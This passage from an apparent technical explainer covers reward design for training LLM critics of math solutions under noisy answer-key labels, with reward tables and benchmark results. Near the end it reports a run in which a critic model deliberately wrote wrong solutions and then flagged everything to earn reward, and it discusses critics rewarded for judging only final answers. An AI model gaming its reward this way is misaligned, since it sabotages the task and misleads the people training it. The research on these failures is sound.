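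Passing still earns more on any right-answer solution whose revisions all succeed, but a critic that is unsure of the answer has a much stronger reason to flag. If revisions never change whether an answer is right, passing earns 0.8*p* on average and flagging earns 0.7 regardless of *p*. The threshold is then 0.875, the same as with a reward ratio of 7 to 1, and false alarms become correspondingly attractive. (In an ordinary GRPO group, normalisation again undoes the change: rewards of 0.7 and 0.8 produce the same advantages as 0 and 1.)

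### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Yang and colleagues used the revision reward to address a different problem. An outcome reward gives full credit for a correct verdict even when the critic guessed or reasoned badly, and they wanted such critiques to receive less credit.

Suppose a solver cancels the 6s in 16/65 and answers 1/5. One critic says "flawed" because digits can't be cancelled that way. Another says "flawed" because 65 is a prime number, which is false. Both earn 0.7 for the verdict. The first critique identifies the actual error, so the solver's revision is more likely to succeed and bring the total to 1.4. The second may mislead the solver and leave the total at 0.7. For wrong-answer solutions like this one, the revised answer is a reasonable test of the critique.

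The test is also noisy, because a solver may find the right answer without help or fail despite a good critique. More revisions per critique would reduce the noise, but Yang and colleagues used only one to save computation. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B improved at both solving and judging on Math-500, whether they trained it on both skills together or only on judging. The answer key again supplied the labels for judging.

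For an early version of *RefCritic*, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the answer key. Its verdict accuracy on AIME 2025 problems rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the solver used the critiques to revise its work, it got only 15.0% of the problems right, compared with 14.5% when it used critiques from the model before fine-tuning. The new critiques often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning, and many gave only vague advice.

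Their remedy was reinforcement learning with two rewards. The critic gets 1 for a verdict that matches the key. If the solution had a wrong answer and the critic flagged it, the critic also gets the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer. This avoids rewarding false alarms on right-answer solutions, but it still penalizes the critic for flagging flawed positives. The critic gets 0 for flagging the marble solution, however clearly it explains the mistake, and 1 for passing it.

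The next table compares the rewards when every revision ends in the right answer.

| Reward | Right answer: pass | Right answer: flag | Wrong answer: pass | Wrong answer: flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (Yang and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Unequal (Yang and colleagues) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Equal, plus revision reward (Yang and colleagues) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| *RefCritic* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

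The table needs no separate columns for sound and flawed reasoning, because none of these rewards depends on it except through the answers.

The revision reward made critiques more useful. Tang and colleagues first trained the Qwen critic for 600 steps on verdicts alone. With 300 more steps of the same training, the solver got 19.6% of AIME 2025 problems right after revision. When those 300 steps included the revision reward, the solver got 21.2%. The gains on AIME 2024 and Olympiad problems were also one to two points.

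The trained critics are also good at locating errors. The one based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has an average F1 of 68.0 on *ProcessBench*, up from 49.7 before this training, and one based on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reaches 77.1, up from 68.8. As with *RL Tango*, the scores don't show whether the critics catch flawed positives. Tang and colleagues also didn't test the revision reward separately on *ProcessBench*, so most of the gain may come from the verdict reward.

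### When criticism makes the answer worse

A false alarm does harm when the solver accepts it. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this by having models answer science questions and then respond to a standard message that challenged the answer, supported it or asked for a check. Qwen3-max's accuracy on biology questions fell from 51.2% to 48.8% after the message.

Their method trains the model that receives the criticism, not the one that writes it. The reward depends on whether the answer was right before and after:

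| Before feedback | After feedback | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Average accuracy after feedback on three science benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.4% to 55.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. Xu and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer brought little improvement, because that reward doesn't distinguish fixing a wrong answer from keeping a right one.

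The reward still doesn't depend on the reasoning. If a critic correctly objects to the marble solution, the solver earns 0.6 whether it repairs step 2 or dismisses the objection and repeats 1/4.

A developer could give the same reward to the critic instead of a verdict reward. If the marble answer stayed at 1/4, flagging and passing the solution would both earn 0.6, so the penalty would disappear. The critic would lose 1.0 for a false alarm that ruined a right answer. This reward would penalize correct flags on flawed positives less than either *RefCritic* or the formula of Yang and colleagues does, but it still wouldn't favor flagging over passing when a flaw doesn't affect the answer. Nobody in these studies has tried it.

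### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Statisticians have a standard method for learning from labels that are sometimes wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to adjust almost any loss function so that its average under the noisy labels equals its average under the true ones. Stempfel and Ralaivola had done this for one loss function in 2009. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) applied the same idea to rewards.

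For a critic, let α be the share of flawed solutions that the answer key labels "sound", and β the share of sound solutions that it labels "flawed". Let R(sound) be the reward a verdict would earn if the label were "sound", and R(flawed) the reward it would earn if the label were "flawed". The corrected reward is

if the label is "sound": [(1 − α) R(sound) − β R(flawed)] / (1 − α − β)

if the label is "flawed": [(1 − β) R(flawed) − α R(sound)] / (1 − α − β)

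With a correct answer key, β is about 0, and the first line reduces to R(sound), the original reward. At the Omni-MATH rates in *ProcessBench*, α is 0.34, and the corrected rewards are as follows.

| | Critic says "flawed" | Critic says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 1.52 | −0.52 |

The correction leaves the penalty on the marble solution unchanged. It compensates by making the verdict on wrong-answer solutions count about twice as much, so it amounts to unequal rewards in a 2-to-1 ratio. A second method by Natarajan and colleagues, which weights the two labels differently, gives the same ratio.

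Of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 500 have wrong answers. With the correction, a critic that flags all 759 earns 1.52 on each of those 500 and 0 on the rest, which averages 1.00 per solution, the same as with perfect labels. But a critic that judges only the answers, flagging the 500 and passing the 259 flawed positives, averages 1.34. Without the correction, the two critics average 0.66 and 1.00, so the critic that judges answers is ahead by 0.34 in both cases.

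This happens because the method assumes the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the solution is really sound or flawed. Here it also depends on the final answer, which the critic can read and often check.

Ordinary GRPO also cancels the correction. The corrected rewards for a wrong-answer solution, 1.52 and −0.52, are a linear rescaling of 1 and 0, so normalisation turns them back into the original advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues had the same problem when training solvers with unreliable reward models, and they also adjusted the standard deviation for the noise. With one reward model, the simple correction lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 76.5% to 72.8%, while the full method raised it to 79.1%. Their largest gain with a real reward model was 6.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B.

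Those gains came from correcting errors made by solvers' reward models, using one pair of error rates for all problems. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) stresses that most methods of this kind need to know the error rates. A critic's developer could estimate α by auditing right-answer solutions, but the calculation above shows that even knowing α exactly doesn't remove the advantage of judging answers.

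Assuming that β is 0 is also optimistic. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of common answer checkers. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and rejections were often caused by a trailing full stop or a line break. Solvers don't produce such forms at the same rates, so these figures aren't estimates of β. But if β were 5%, the corrected rewards on a right-answer solution would be 1.08 for passing it and −0.08 for flagging it. The correction would then slightly increase the penalty for flagging flawed positives.

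### Systematic errors need different remedies

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues model when reward errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. By the earlier formula for random errors, an α of 0.34 would only slow a critic's learning. In practice, though, even random errors can do lasting harm. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small Qwen2.5 solvers trained with random reward errors stayed less accurate even with much more computation.

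Several results from 2026 show that systematic errors can behave quite differently. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Zhu and Kang in which the wrong reference answers were ones the solver itself tended to give. A correction related to the one above failed even when it used the true error rates. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

The total error rate is also a poor guide to the damage. Egashira and colleagues took their checker that accepted answers close to the right one and restricted the errors it accepted to one side, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the solvers ended up worse, probably because the checker now pushed them consistently in one direction. A developer who reduces the number of flawed positives therefore can't assume that the harm will fall in proportion.

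The same experiments suggest that outcome labels are more likely to make a critic plateau than collapse. When the checker rewarded a common habit, performance plateaued if outputs with that habit were correct more often than others, and collapsed if they were correct less often. Judging a solution by its answer is a habit of the first kind, since it gives the right verdict on the reasoning for 74% of the Omni-MATH solutions. This is only an analogy, because the experiments concerned solvers doing arithmetic, not critics.

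Egashira and colleagues also tried switching periodically to a perfect checker. Using it at every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the solvers kept the habit that the faulty checker wrongly rewarded and also learned to do the sum correctly. A critic can't satisfy both rewards, because it has to either flag the marble solution or pass it. A developer who alternates the answer key with trusted step labels may therefore need the trusted labels more often than these solvers needed the perfect checker.

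### Dropping right answers to hard problems

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) notes that when only one kind of label is unreliable, the task becomes learning from reliable examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. Wrong-answer solutions are the reliable examples here, and right-answer solutions can be treated as unlabelled. The simplest way to act on this is to leave out right-answer solutions to hard problems, because those solutions are the most likely to be flawed. The developer can find these solutions without a judge, because the solver's success rate on each problem shows which problems are hard.

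The next table shows what would happen if a developer trained on the *ProcessBench* solutions but dropped the right-answer solutions to OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH problems.

| | All solutions | Right answers to hard problems dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer solutions | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Right-answer solutions | 1,700 | 700 |
| Of these, flawed | 521 | 101 |
| Flawed-positive rate | 30.6% | 14.4% |
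| Sound solutions | 1,179 | 599 |

This removes 81% of the wrong labels without annotation, but it also removes about half the sound solutions. The critic no longer loses reward for flagging flawed reasoning in a solution to an Olympiad problem when the final answer is right.

The critic loses reward for an unjustified objection only on sound solutions, so it needs them to learn restraint. With the sound solutions to the hard problems removed, all 1,000 remaining solutions to those problems are labelled "flawed", and a critic can earn full reward on them by recognising that a problem is hard. On the original set, that critic would wrongly flag all 580 sound solutions to the hard problems.

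In experiments by Yang and colleagues, only about 10% of the solutions by their 7-billion-parameter model were right early in training, and about 45% late in training. A critic trained on a random sample of these solutions, most of them wrong, became too inclined to flag. Its accuracy on a balanced test was 74.9%, compared with 78.6% when the researchers kept one right and one wrong solution per problem. Giving a larger reward for the rarer label resulted in 77.4%. In a run that trained the model only as a critic, on solutions it was still producing itself, it wrote wrong solutions on purpose and then labelled every solution wrong, apparently because this was an easier way to earn reward.

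A developer who drops right-answer solutions should therefore put back some that are confirmed to be sound. If only 100 are added to the 1,000 wrong-answer solutions, a critic that flags everything would still earn 91% of the reward. With 100 of each, it would earn 50%. But balancing the set doesn't by itself teach the critic to catch flawed positives, since it can still earn full reward by checking only the final answer.

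The search for sound solutions can supply the missing examples. At the Omni-MATH rate, people would have to read about 207 right-answer solutions to find 100 sound ones. The other 107 would be flawed positives, which the developer can also keep and label "flawed".
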